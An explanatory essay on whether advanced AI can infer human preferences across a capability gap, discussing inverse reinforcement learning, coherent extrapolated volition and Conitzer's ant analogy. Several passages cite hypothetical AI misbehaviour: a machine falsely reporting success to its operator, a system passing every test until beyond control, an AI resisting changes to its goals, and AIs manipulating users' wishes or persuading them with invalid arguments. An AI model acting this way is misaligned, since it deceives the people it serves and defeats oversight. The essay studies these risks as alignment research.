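# Whether advanced AI can reliably infer human preferences across a large capability gap

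## What inferring a preference means and what a capability gap changes

Preference inference means working out what someone wants from what they do, what they say, and which results they approve of. People routinely do this with one another, and economists do it with purchase records. Since about 2000, computer scientists have tried to build machines that can do it too, largely because nobody has found a way to write down in advance everything a machine should aim for.

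*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) explains why it is hard to build a machine far more intelligent than people that reliably learns what to value. Human goals are complicated, they depend on culture and context, and the people who hold them can't state them fully. Soares considers two approaches. In the first, people label many outcomes as good or bad and the machine learns to rate new ones, much as an image classifier learns to recognise cats. But the same labels can fit more than one rule, so the machine may learn the wrong one. Soares retells an old parable about a program that seemed to have learned to spot tanks hidden among trees but had learned to detect dull light, because the tank pictures were all taken on a cloudy day. In the second approach, the machine builds a model of its operator and infers the operator's preferences from it. This is closer to how people understand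 each other, and it raises the question of how well a machine can infer the preferences of a person much less capable than itself.

A capability gap is a large difference in knowledge, foresight or reasoning between an AI and the people whose preferences it infers. Such a gap could make inference easier or harder. A better reasoner should make better guesses about anything, including people. But the AI is guessing the wants of people who understand much less than it does, and who may be unable to tell whether it guessed right.

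### The guest and the bowl of chips

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use the example of a party guest to show how little behaviour can reveal about preferences. The guest sits near a bowl of potato chips and soon eats nearly all of them, and the host has to decide whether to refill it. The host can't tell from the eating alone, because the guest may love chips or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl.

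Cho
ice, preference and stated wish are different things here. The guest's *choice* is the act of taking another chip. A *preference* is a ranking of outcomes, such as the guest's preferring to have stopped after five. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines it as a subjective comparative evaluation, somebody's view that one thing is better than another. On the most common reading, that makes it a state of mind rather than an action. (In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without referring to the mind, but economists largely didn't adopt his proposal.) A *stated wish* is what the guest tells the host, which may be "oh, leave them, I'm fine", said out of politeness.

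*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defines *values* as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely means to something else. The guest's values might include looking after their health or being good company. Finally, an *interest* is whatever is in fact good for the guest, which may depend on something they don't know, such as that they have high blood pressure.

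Research on AI often treats preferences and values as the same thing. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences in their place. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues object that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a ranking alone leaves out why anyone holds it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) points out that preference data mix a person's values with everything else that influences a choice, so an economist who wants to exclude choices made under addiction has to base that judgement on something outside the data.

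### From wants to behaviour, and back again

A *policy* is a full description of what an agent does in each situation, for instance "takes a chip whenever the bowl is in reach and the conversation flags". A *reward function* gives each outcome or action a number for how much the agent wants it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the term *planner* for whatever turns those wants into actions, including all the person's errors and limits. If R is the reward function, p the planner and π the policy, then p(R) = π.

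An observer sees at most the policy π and has to infer the reward R from it. The guest's empty bowl could result from a strong liking for chips and a planner that serves it well, or from a mild liking and a planner with poor impulse control.

Evidence of a person's preferences can come from behaviour, speech or ratings. Behaviour includes more than deliberate demonstrations. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, note that people also reveal something about what they want when they push a robot's arm aside, switch the robot off in a panic, or leave shoes neatly lined up by the door. Speech includes instructions, complaints and answers to questions. A rating can be a score, a reward or punishment, or a choice between two results. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training chatbots to give answers that people approve of, relies on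 such choices.

Jeon and colleagues fit all of these into one scheme. Each piece of evidence counts as a choice from a set of options, including options the person never consciously considered (whoever switched the robot off could have left it running). The scheme then assumes Boltzmann rationality, meaning that people pick better options more often, with some random error:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · r(c))

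Here r(c) is the reward of option c, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random. If one of two options has a reward one unit higher, a person with β = 1 picks it about 73% of the time, and a person with β = 3 picks it about 95% of the time.

Suppose the host starts out thinking it equally likely that each further chip is worth +1 to the guest or −1. Leaving a chip is worth 0, and β = 1. Each chip the guest eats then multiplies the odds in favour of "wants more" by e, about 2.7, so after ten chips the odds are roughly 22,000 to one. If the guest was eating absent-mindedly, the host is now almost certain of the wrong answer, and an eleventh chip will make the host more certain of it. This is called misspecification. The model of human choice has the wrong form, so more data doesn't correct it.

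Kleinberg and colleagues build a similar mistake into a model of an online platform. Each user has an impulsive side and a deliberate side, and after each item, with probability p, the impulsive side continues to the next one before the deliberate side can decide. Longer visits mean happier users when p is zero, but otherwise visits can grow longer while users get less out of them. The modelled platform aims only at its users' welfare, so greed can't explain the mistake.

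*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) reports surveys and feed-building tasks with young adults in the United States, and concludes that ranking posts by what users say they want is a promising complement to ranking by what holds their attention. Participants tended to blame the platforms' commercial incentives for the difference between the two. They may well be right about real companies, but the model shows that the difference would remain even if the motive changed.

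### Four parts of the gap

The host and the guest are roughly equals, but an AI might differ from the person it serves in at least four ways. Each difference could help or harm the inference.

The AI may know facts that the guest doesn't. Suppose the chips contain traces of peanut and the guest, who is allergic, hasn't read the packet. An AI that has read it can tell that the guest wants a snack and mistakenly believes this one is safe. A host who hasn't read it either would see only someone enjoying the food. But if the AI assumes the guest has read the packet too, the choice will look like a wish for an allergic reaction.

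The AI may also see further ahead, which helps when it can predict tonight what the guest would regret tomorrow. But when people don't foresee a consequence, their choice is weak evidence of how they rank it. Choosing a degree at eighteen, for example, doesn't show how someone would rank the lives it might lead to at fifty. Speed adds to the difficulty. Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that people probably couldn't give immediate and continuous direction to systems working at superhuman speed, so those systems would have to make sound decisions by default in situations nobody had foreseen.

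Such a machine could also find options that people never imagined, which is much of the reason for wanting one. Soares describes a search algorithm that was set to design an oscillating circuit and, on real hardware, turned the tracks of its circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby machines. Nobody had thought of that option, so nobody had said whether it was acceptable. Behaviour is a poor guide to what people would want in such cases because, as Gabriel notes, it gives reliable information only about choices people actually face. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, compares people to ants that try to direct humans, and argues that a superintelligent AI would probably have options that human concepts fit awkwardly at best.

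For options like these, there may be no preference to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes an incomplete ranking that reflection would complete in exactly one way from one that could be completed in several ways, or not at all. In the first case, a better reasoner might find the answer before the person does. In the others, greater intelligence doesn't reveal an answer, and an AI that reports one has made it up.

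Finally, the AI may be a different kind of mind. People guess at what others want partly by consulting their own wants. Conitzer considers an AI that has no such inner experience to consult, like a colour scientist who knows all the physics of red but has never seen it. Soares imagines a learner that spends its first week asking its operators about wind patterns and its second asking about elevation. It asks whether happy-looking human shapes need to have brains only long after everyone has lost interest, though a person would see at once that this question matters more. An AI without such experience may have some advantage, since people who consult themselves also project their own tastes onto others, though this is a guess. It is also unclear how different in kind an AI trained on human writing would be.

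### Why more intelligence might help, and why it might not

The optimistic case is fairly strong. Inferring a preference is a problem of reasoning from evidence, and a more capable system has more evidence and reasons better. It can compare one guest with a million others and find that people who eat like this often complain afterwards. It can also consider many explanations for an empty bowl, where a hurried host considers only one. Language models already give sensible answers to many everyday questions about what people would want, even though nobody wrote those answers down as rules.

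There is a little direct evidence on whether greater competence makes a model resemble people less. *CogGym* (2026) compares AI models with human participants across 258 psychology experiments. In the eleven experiments whose source papers reported accuracy, the better Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did relative to people, the more closely its answers matched theirs (r = .72). This is evidence against the idea that models' judgements diverge from people's as the models surpass them. But the 95% interval is wide (.19 to .93), and most people do well in these experiments, so the right answer tends to be the one people give. The result is weaker evidence about cases where people go wrong and the model doesn't.

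Those cases illustrate the first half of the worry, which is that an AI has to model a person's limits to infer their preferences correctly. A strong chess player can find the best move in a beginner's position more easily than predict which bad move the beginner will play, and it is hard to tell from the bad move alone what the beginner was trying to achieve.

Second, the person can't check the result. Soares gives the example of an operator who asks a machine to hide a friend in danger. The machine might take the friend to safety. Or it might abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, report success, and use the resources it saved to make the operator's life nicer. An operator who believes the report may prefer the second outcome from what they can see, but would be horrified to learn the truth. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* gives a darker example, in which an imaginary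 wish-granting device has a button for users to press if they regret the outcome. A burning beam kills the user before they can press it, so the device records no regret and the wish counts as a success by that measure.

Explaining things to the person doesn't fully fix this. Soares worries that a very capable search for persuasive arguments would find some that are persuasive even though they are invalid, and that anyone who had heard one could no longer judge it soundly. How much this matters depends on the size of the gap. If people could follow an AI's reasoning given enough time and help, they could still give useful input. Conitzer considers that possibility but sees no good reason to be confident in it.

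### Knowing and caring

An AI could infer human preferences correctly and still not act on them. Soares compares this to evolution. In a loose sense, natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable for the sake of reproduction. People understand this and still use contraceptives. Similarly, a machine that understands exactly what its builders meant needn't act on it unless they built it to.

Writers on AI risk often tell a story about a genie that understands what a person means by a wish but has no stake in it. The story answers the objection that any system clever enough to be dangerous must be clever enough to understand what people mean, so they could just tell it to do that. Much of the argument depends on timing, because programmers have to give the first version its goals while it is still too weak to grasp what they mean, and while they understand their own values imperfectly.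 By the time the system understands those values better than they do, it judges any proposed change to its goals by the goals it already has. Yudkowsky and Soares were still making the point in their 2025 book. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a review of that book (Huntington, 2026), quotes the line "That doesn't come free" from a passage on whether a superintelligence that understood the human sense of wonder would act to preserve it.

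Inferring a preference means knowing what someone wants, which is separate from acting on it. When an AI acts against someone's wishes, it can be hard to tell from outside whether it misread them or read them perfectly and pursued something else. Inference would have succeeded in the case Soares warns about, in which a system aware of its operators' disapproval might pass every test until it was beyond their control.

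### Overlooking and overshooting

A machine's inference about what a person wants can leave something out or go too far. *Overlooking* means missing a preference the person has. Soares opens with a machine told to cure cancer without harming the patient, and points out that this instruction doesn't rule out stealing resources, spreading robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere, or kidnapping people for experiments. Everyone who wanted the cure wanted none of this, but it hadn't occurred to them to say so. The more plans a machine can generate, the more of these unspoken preferences it will encounter.

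*Overshooting* means acting on a preference further than the person wanted. The host who refills the bowl is right that the guest likes chips, but serves more than the guest wanted. The guest can still see the full bowl and push it away. Kleinberg and colleagues extend the example to a host who can precisely engineer the chips so that guests eat as many as possible. They think a platform does much the same when it selects from a vast amount of content whatever will keep people scrolling.

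## Deciding which wishes to infer

A guest eating from a bowl of chips wants more of them, but would want a different snack if told the chips contained traces of peanut. After thinking at length about the life they'd like to lead, the guest might wish they didn't care for salty food at all. A doctor who knew about the guest's blood pressure might take the bowl away regardless of what the guest said. A host who wants to infer the guest's wishes has to decide which of these to look for, and can't settle that by watching the guest eat.

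An AI's builders face the same choice. They could aim it at people's present wishes, the wishes people would have if they were better informed, the wishes they would reach after long reflection, or their welfare as the AI judges it. There is more evidence about present wishes than about the other targets, which depend more on the AI's reasoning. This is appealing if the AI reasons much better than people do, but it gives people less to check the AI against.

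### Present wishes and better-informed ones

People can state their present wishes, act on them and complain when an AI gets them wrong. An AI that keeps to them also has little room to impose its own ideas. The trouble is that present wishes often rest on false beliefs. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands over box A has done what Fred asked and hasn't helped him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *volition* is for box B, because Fred would have chosen it had he known. (This still leaves open what to do. A helper could tell Fred, give him box B, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let him learn to choose boxes more carefully.)

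As with the peanuts, the AI's extra knowledge helps here. The goal is still Fred's own, and Fred can confirm the inference by looking inside.

Other wishes are less stable. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form their preferences partly through dealing with an AI, and hold them at several levels, from passing wants to long-term commitments. It's then unclear which level should take priority. An AI that aims only to satisfy expressed wishes could also succeed by changing them, and a measure of satisfaction wouldn't show whether it had. A more capable AI would presumably also be better at changing people's wishes.

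More information solves only part of this problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an AI could aim at informed preferences when people change their minds because they learned a fact or thought harder, since the later preference then corrects the earlier one. But people also lose interest in things they once loved, take up an art so that they will come to appreciate it, or lower their hopes to fit bad circumstances. They may be no better informed after these changes than before, so asking what they would want if they were informed doesn't settle whether the AI should serve their earlier or later preferences.

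### Wishes after reflection

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should start by working out humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which he described as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. The AI extrapolates by predicting where those changes would lead. The result is coherent to the extent that many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree. A strong and settled wish among 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one among 60%, so this differs from a majority vote.

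Another story about Fred shows the appeal. Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind finds that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified by the plan if he hated Steve less. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition doesn't include killing Steve. Correcting Fred's factual beliefs might not have given this answer, because the answer depends on what kind of person Fred wants to be. The same reasoning allows for moral progress. People once treated slavery as normal, and an AI that locked in present opinion might preserve some practice that later generations would find just as appalling.

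The essay gives three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. *Muddle* is how much the result contradicts itself, as with someone who won't want a banana if they get one and will complain if they don't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At short distance the person would readily agree with it, at medium distance they would need a long education first, and at long distance they would find it incomprehensible.

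Distance matters most for a capability gap, because a better reasoner can extrapolate further than anyone can follow. Yudkowsky proposes trusting a distant "no" much more than a distant "yes". If our remote future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp, that might be a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but it's a poor reason to fill people's lives with them. And if the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the young AI should call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess. The proposal was unsettled even then, though. In the same essay, Yudkowsky calls the text already obsolete and moves the rules about agreement and influence out of the core design, saying they might or might not belong there.

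Yudkowsky also thinks people shouldn't act on long-distance extrapolations of one another's wishes. In his view, a helpful friend should stop at the point where the other person would readily agree, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering in others' lives "for their own good". An AI might have neither fault, but the person whose wishes it was extrapolating couldn't tell it from an AI that had both.

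Critics object to the authority that the proposal gives to a hypothetical person. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome* (2025) questions whether an idealised state reflects human values more truly than the messy preferences people express now. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) likewise finds little use in picturing a hidden goal of humanity that an AI must help people discover. Yudkowsky's essay partly answers these objections, because it doubts that any grand theory of value is waiting to be discovered and expects that people will have to make some of the decisions themselves, but the proposal still lets the idealised verdict override people's present one.

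I think it is harder to choose which experiences should shape the guest's preferences. Suppose a year in a monastery would make the guest an ascetic and a year at cookery school would make them a gourmet.

Both years add knowledge and time for thought. Perhaps nothing about the guest as they are now determines which year counts as reflection and which as distortion. A more intelligent AI could predict both outcomes perfectly and still be unable to choose between them.

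### Welfare as the AI judges it

An AI could instead aim at what is good for people. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues for making human flourishing the goal, because what people prefer often differs from what is good for them. Users may prefer flattery over the truth, or a quick answer over understanding the subject. An AI that aimed at welfare wouldn't have to help people harm themselves, and its superior knowledge of subjects such as health would be an advantage.

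The danger of an AI that acts on people's welfare is that it would also decide what welfare includes. Yudkowsky cites the science-fiction story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect people from death and pain but care nothing for their liberty. Better builders would include liberty, but any list can leave something out, and an AI that treats objections as mistakes about what is good for people has lost its best means of finding the omission. A simpler problem is that someone can prefer a risky expedition to a long and comfortable life, and an AI that overrules them for their own good is no longer trying to do what they want.

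### Narrow and ambitious value learning

The effect of a capability gap also depends on how much the AI tries to learn. In his 2015 Arbital essay *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes two ends of a range. A *narrow* value learner works out what someone is trying to do in the task at hand, such as get an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fix one bug in a program without adding others. It may correct errors that the user would recognise as errors, but it doesn't replace the user's plans with very different ones.

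An *ambitious* value learner tries to find out what the person wants over the very long term. If the person died tomorrow, it could go on pursuing their goals. If humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would have wanted.

Ambitious learning therefore needs answers to questions where people are unsure or contradict themselves, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's. It also needs answers about things nobody has experienced, including technologies that don't exist yet. Christiano doubts that there is a single "what I want" in many of these cases, and finds it unclear how to solve the problem even with unlimited computing power.

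The capability gap hurts ambitious learning more than narrow learning. A narrow learner acts in situations much like those its evidence comes from, and a user will notice a mistake such as an appointment booked for the wrong day. An ambitious learner has to apply its conclusions in situations far from those its evidence covers. The more capable it is, the further its plans can go from familiar life, and the less able people are to judge the results.

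But narrow learning may lose much of the benefit of having a very capable AI, which could make far better long-term plans than people can. Christiano suggests several ways round this. The AI could learn goals that serve many other aims, such as gaining resources or keeping people in control of their AI systems, and pursue them using its full abilities. It could learn how people want to deliberate and help them do so with fewer errors. Or people could combine many small bits of help to carry out plans they couldn't manage alone.

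These suggestions reduce the problem but don't remove it. An AI that pursues "meaningful human control" with all its ingenuity needs a concept of control that still works for strategies no person has thought of. An AI that knows its user collects dollars, but doesn't know why, can't easily tell when dollars have stopped being useful.

### Humans in the service of ants

Conitzer explores the widest version of the gap by supposing that ants have somehow aligned humans with ants' interests. The humans must do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts, which needn't be what we would think good for ants. Conitzer assumes that the ants' minds stay roughly as they are and that each kind of alignment is technically possible, then asks whether it would be desirable. The chapter presents seven short memoirs by humans living under different arrangements, the first six of which follow.

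| Memoir | What the humans do | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters | They never develop science, so they have no idea what to do when disease strikes |
| 2 | Seek the satisfaction of killing anteaters that threaten a colony | They farm anteaters and release them beside colonies |
| 3 | Study the world in their spare time but keep to the old tasks | They identify the deadly fungus, and the colonies still collapse |
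| 4 | Give the ants information and never intervene | They can convey where food is but can't explain infection |
| 5 | Use their own theories, but take only actions ants could recognise | They lead infected ants away, but an antifungal is off limits |
| 6 | Protect the ant hill as a sacred concept and do as they like elsewhere | They fill the galaxy with laboratories to keep ants safe, while the ants stay on Earth and can never spread |

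Several of these arrangements resemble real proposals. Memoir 4 corresponds to an AI that may only answer questions, and Memoir 2 to an AI that exploits a badly chosen reward. In most stories about bad rewards, people could have foreseen the outcome, but the ants couldn't have foreseen anteater farms, and nobody could explain the farms to them afterwards.

In four of the six cases, disease destroys colonies. What the ants would want is fairly clear, since nearly everything they do helps to keep the colony alive, but they can't understand the remedy. A rule that humans should infer the ants' goals and choose their own methods would also allow the anteater farm, which ants can't distinguish from an antifungal.

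The seventh memoir is about goals as well as methods. Its writer is a lowly engineer of ant spaceships who accelerates some ants to nearly the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly for them and they can watch other colonies develop at high speed. The engineer does this because the Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided that the ants would probably want it if they could understand what humans understand.

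The Council long ago gave up discussing such things with the ants and instead interprets their wishes from observations and what little communication is possible. Humans have many rival theories of how to do this, and the engineer may submit more, though nobody has had time to study the existing ones. The spaceship decision was controversial within the Council, but nobody has been able to imagine a better structure for making such decisions. The Council has moved on to what ants would want in "Schrödinger's Ant" scenarios, a joke about Schrödinger's cat.

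Conitzer doubts that the Council's question means anything, even though the Council has good intentions, vast knowledge and an awareness of its own uncertainty. The ants would have to change to understand spaceships and relativity. There are presumably many ways to turn an ant into something that understands physics, and the resulting creatures might want different things. The Council would then be in the same position as someone choosing between the monastery and the cookery school, but with far less of the original creature left to guide the choice.

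The Council might fall back on maximising the ants' pleasure minus their pain. Conitzer replies that this would reflect the Council's own view of what is good for ants more than what the ants want. Some moral realists, who believe there are facts about right and wrong, might accept this because a superintelligent AI would be more likely than they are to discover those facts. But Conitzer asks whether they would still accept it if the right thing turned out to be letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a society of lizards.

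### How far the analogy reaches

Conitzer suggests that many talented researchers work on methods that seem to fail for the ants because they have a smaller gap in mind. On this view, a superintelligent AI might understand each subject only about as well as a very talented person could after a lifetime of study, so people could still follow it with help. One argument for this is that human intelligence is already near some natural limit, which Conitzer finds implausible given how recently humans appeared. A better argument is that language, culture and AI tutors let human understanding keep growing. That is enough only if nothing important is permanently beyond human brains, and Conitzer points out that people still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century of studying it.

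The gap may also be uneven. An AI could far exceed people in speed or engineering while understanding other things no better than they do. Conitzer finds this more realistic, and existing alignment methods might well suit such an AI. Another option is to limit an AI to actions people understand. This would leave many opportunities unused, but people might reasonably accept that loss, provided they acknowledge it.

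People also have language, which the ants lack. Grace (2023) argues that ants could do plenty of useful work for humans, such as cleaning pipes, in exchange for sugar, but that the two can't trade because they can't communicate. An AI, however, can talk to people. Grace also considers the objection that people would lack most of the AI's concepts, and replies that a useful bargain needs very few. For example, relations with ants would be much better if humans could tell them, "Go over there and we won't kill you."

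Inferring preferences takes more understanding than bargaining, because each side of a bargain only has to recognise its own gain. But language lets people state general wishes that cover cases they have never imagined. In Yudkowsky's essay, a version of Fred who has never heard of a solar system still wouldn't want an AI to cover one in paperclips. Unlike the ants, people can also have wishes about the Council itself, including how it interprets them. They might want it to leave them alone unless they ask, or never to act on a theory they can't follow.

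Asking people questions can also help them work out an answer. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a system in which a language model leads users through a dialogue about their values before an AI learns from their preferences. This resembles a modest form of extrapolated volition in which the actual person does the reflecting. It has the weakness that *Constructive Alignment* identifies, because the questions help form the preferences. A much more capable questioner could also steer the answers.

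The ant analogy seems too pessimistic about most decisions, including many where the methods are unfamiliar but the results are familiar. It is stronger when the results themselves are hard to explain in human terms. Even then, a person, unlike an ant, can tell the AI not to go ahead. That gives the AI a preference to respect, although the person may miss out on something they would have loved.

### Values and roles instead of preferences

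Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the assumption behind all of this, that preferences of some kind are the right thing to look for, because a ranking leaves out a person's reasons. Without the reasons, an AI is unlikely to extend the ranking to new options in a way the person would endorse. The guest might prefer an apple to the chips because they care about their health or because they dislike the noise of crunching, and these reasons lead to different choices at the next party.

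Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages, in which a person *evaluates* the options by separate standards, such as beauty or helpfulness, *commensurates* those standards by weighing them against one another where possible, and then *decides*. The second stage can fail, as when somebody considering emigration may be unable to rank political freedom against material security. A reward function that gives each outcome one number hides this failure. Such functions work well enough for buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are used to trading cost against quality. The researchers therefore think learning a reward function suits narrow tasks but falls short of the ambitious aim.

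Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead to align an AI with standards for its role, which everyone with a stake should negotiate. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants or carelessly apply preferences from one context to another. When options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice and doesn't pretend to know which is best. It lets people's values change without manipulating them, and it may refuse to harm others. They think current training already works partly this way, because the people who rate chatbot answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or truthful, not what would be best for their own lives.

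This approach handles the Council's problem better than a search for hidden preferences does. A good assistant could admit that the ants have no view on relativity and leave them on the ground. But the assistant still has to learn what each user wants, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge. The role only guides how it acts on what it infers. Concepts such as "manipulation" may also become unclear when the AI has options that no human assistant ever had.

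Agreeing on the standards may also be difficult. *Position* (2026) argues that even coherent and legitimate human preferences often lead societies into dysfunction. It proposes that AI should aim at competence within non-negotiable standards of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and adapt to people's differing values only within them. Yet *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), which collected open-ended answers, found that people who agree on truthfulness can mean conflicting things by it. Respondents disagreed openly about how human-like an AI should be and how strict its safeguards should be.

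## Separating what people want from the mistakes they make

Whichever wishes an AI is trying to infer, most of its evidence is what people do and say. But people often act against their own wishes, like the guest with the chips. The AI therefore has to decide how much of an action came from wanting its result and how much from impulse, habit or advertising.

### Many reward functions fit the same behaviour

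*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took the easiest case, in which the person makes no mistakes. Even then, many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. One of them gives every outcome the same reward, since someone who doesn't care what happens can't choose wrongly. Ng and Russell suggest picking the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. That excludes total indifference, but it's a rule of thumb, and it could exaggerate a slight preference for tea over coffee.

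Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, changes no choices. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates this kind of ambiguity from the kind where two reward functions agree in one setting but would disagree in another. An observer can resolve the second kind by watching someone in enough different settings. A commuter who always takes the coast road may love the sea or may just want the fastest route, and watching the same commuter in a city where the fastest road runs inland would show which.

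*Identifiability* means whether the evidence, however much there is, could settle what the preferences are. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) works out which reward functions fit a given policy in a single setting. They can differ by a bonus for entering a place that the person loses again on leaving it:

R′ = R + γΥ(s′) − Υ(s)

Here Υ gives each place a number, s is where the person was, s′ is where they go next, and γ discounts future rewards. Ignoring the discount, suppose the commuter gains ten points on reaching the town centre and loses ten on leaving it. Every trip that starts and ends at home then has the same total score as before, so their driving doesn't reveal the bonus.

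An AI may not need to learn a person's exact reward function. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a reward function is good enough for choosing actions if it has the same optimal policies as the true one. Language can also help narrow down what a person wants. *Masked IRL* (2025) trains robots on demonstrations together with instructions in ordinary language, which it uses to work out which features of the scene matter to the person.

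### A person who always orders cake

All of this assumes that people choose well. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p, which turns the person's wants into actions, such that p(R) = π. The proof is simply to let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives.

Suppose a diner always orders cake and never salad. At least three accounts fit.

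| Account | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | How the planner chooses | Predicted order | What the diner would want served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes cake | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest immediate reward | Cake | Cake |
| Hates cake | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest immediate reward | Cake | Salad |
| Doesn't care | 0 | 0 | Orders cake whatever the rewards are | Cake | Either |

All three accounts predict cake at every meal, so observing a thousand more meals wouldn't help us choose between them. New settings don't help either, though they did with the commuter. Suppose the restaurant adds a fruit tart and the diner switches to it. On the first account, they like tart even more than cake. On the second, they hate it even more. On the third, they are someone who orders tart when it is available. The second account sounds absurd for cake, but milder versions of it are familiar, since many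 smokers would say they do every day what they most want to stop doing.

How much could an AI lose by acting on the wrong account? Armstrong and Mindermann measure this by *regret*, the difference between the best result possible by the person's true reward function and the result the AI gets. (This is a technical term and has nothing to do with feeling sorry.) They apply a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for AIs with corrupted reward signals. Whatever policy π the AI follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst regret that any policy could have under any reward function:

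max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Every reward function is compatible with what the AI has seen, so it can't rule out the one under which its choice is worst. In the restaurant, let rewards run from −1 to 1 and let the AI choose the meal. The worst mistake is to serve cake to someone for whom cake is worth −1 and salad 1, which gives a regret of 2. If the AI instead chooses between them by tossing a coin, that diner's expected reward is 0 when 1 was possible, so the expected regret is 1. The same holds if the diner's tastes are reversed. No strategy guarantees a lower expected regret. The coin toss ignores the diner's past orders, so the AI could get the same guarantee without having observed the diner.

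### Why a preference for simple explanations doesn't help

The natural reply is that it is contrived to suppose someone hates cake and always chooses what they hate, and that a sensible observer would prefer a simpler explanation. People solve many similar problems by preferring simplicity. For example, infinitely many curves fit any finite set of measurements, and scientists choose between them by favoring simpler ones.

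To test this reply, Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any account of the diner has to contain enough information to generate the diner's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour itself. The three accounts in the table add little to that program. The first, for instance, adds "give 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else" and "take the highest". These *degenerate* accounts are therefore among the simplest possible.

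A reasonable account, one that separates wants from mistakes as people would, seems to need much more detail. For example, *anchoring* leads people to offer more for something after seeing an unrelated high number, which in one experiment was the last digits of their social security number. A full account would have to specify how strong the effect is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and which people are more prone to it. If all this adds length, a search for the simplest account will return something like the table instead.

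This last step is a conjecture, and its weak point is the assumption that a reasonable account is *more* complicated than human behaviour. The account is surely complicated, but so is the behaviour. If people's brains contain something like wants and something like a decision procedure, the shortest program for their behaviour might use both, and a search for simplicity would then find them first. Physicists could likewise describe the universe by a single law that lists every event, but looking for simple laws has worked well for them.

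Armstrong and Mindermann support the conjecture with evidence that judgements of rationality depend on who makes them. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagreed about which answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles was rational, and some changed their minds when an experimenter argued with them. An account of someone's mistakes therefore includes information about whoever wrote it, and that information isn't in the person's behaviour. This makes the conjecture plausible but doesn't prove it.

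Another of their results doesn't depend on the conjecture. Any account of a person can be changed by reversing the sign of every reward and making the planner treat each reward function as it used to treat the opposite one. The two changes cancel out, so the behaviour is the same, and the description is about as long because "take the lowest" needs no more code than "take the highest". Simplicity therefore can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. Even if the physicists' example shows that simplicity can find the right parts inside a person, somebody still has to specify the sign of the rewards.

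Other definitions of simplicity don't avoid this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann get much the same result when they also count how long the programs take to run. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complicated would exclude all three accounts in the table, but it could still allow a mixture, such as one where the diner is indifferent at lunch and loves everything they order at dinner.

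### What a more intelligent observer could add

A far more capable AI would still face this problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies even to an observer who knows the person's whole policy and can predict every action perfectly. Such an observer knows what the diner will order on every day of their life, and what they'll say if someone asks why. Greater intelligence can bring a real AI closer to that level of knowledge.

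Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that we can't derive how things ought to be from any description of how they are. Similarly, a description of everything the diner does leaves out which actions are mistakes.

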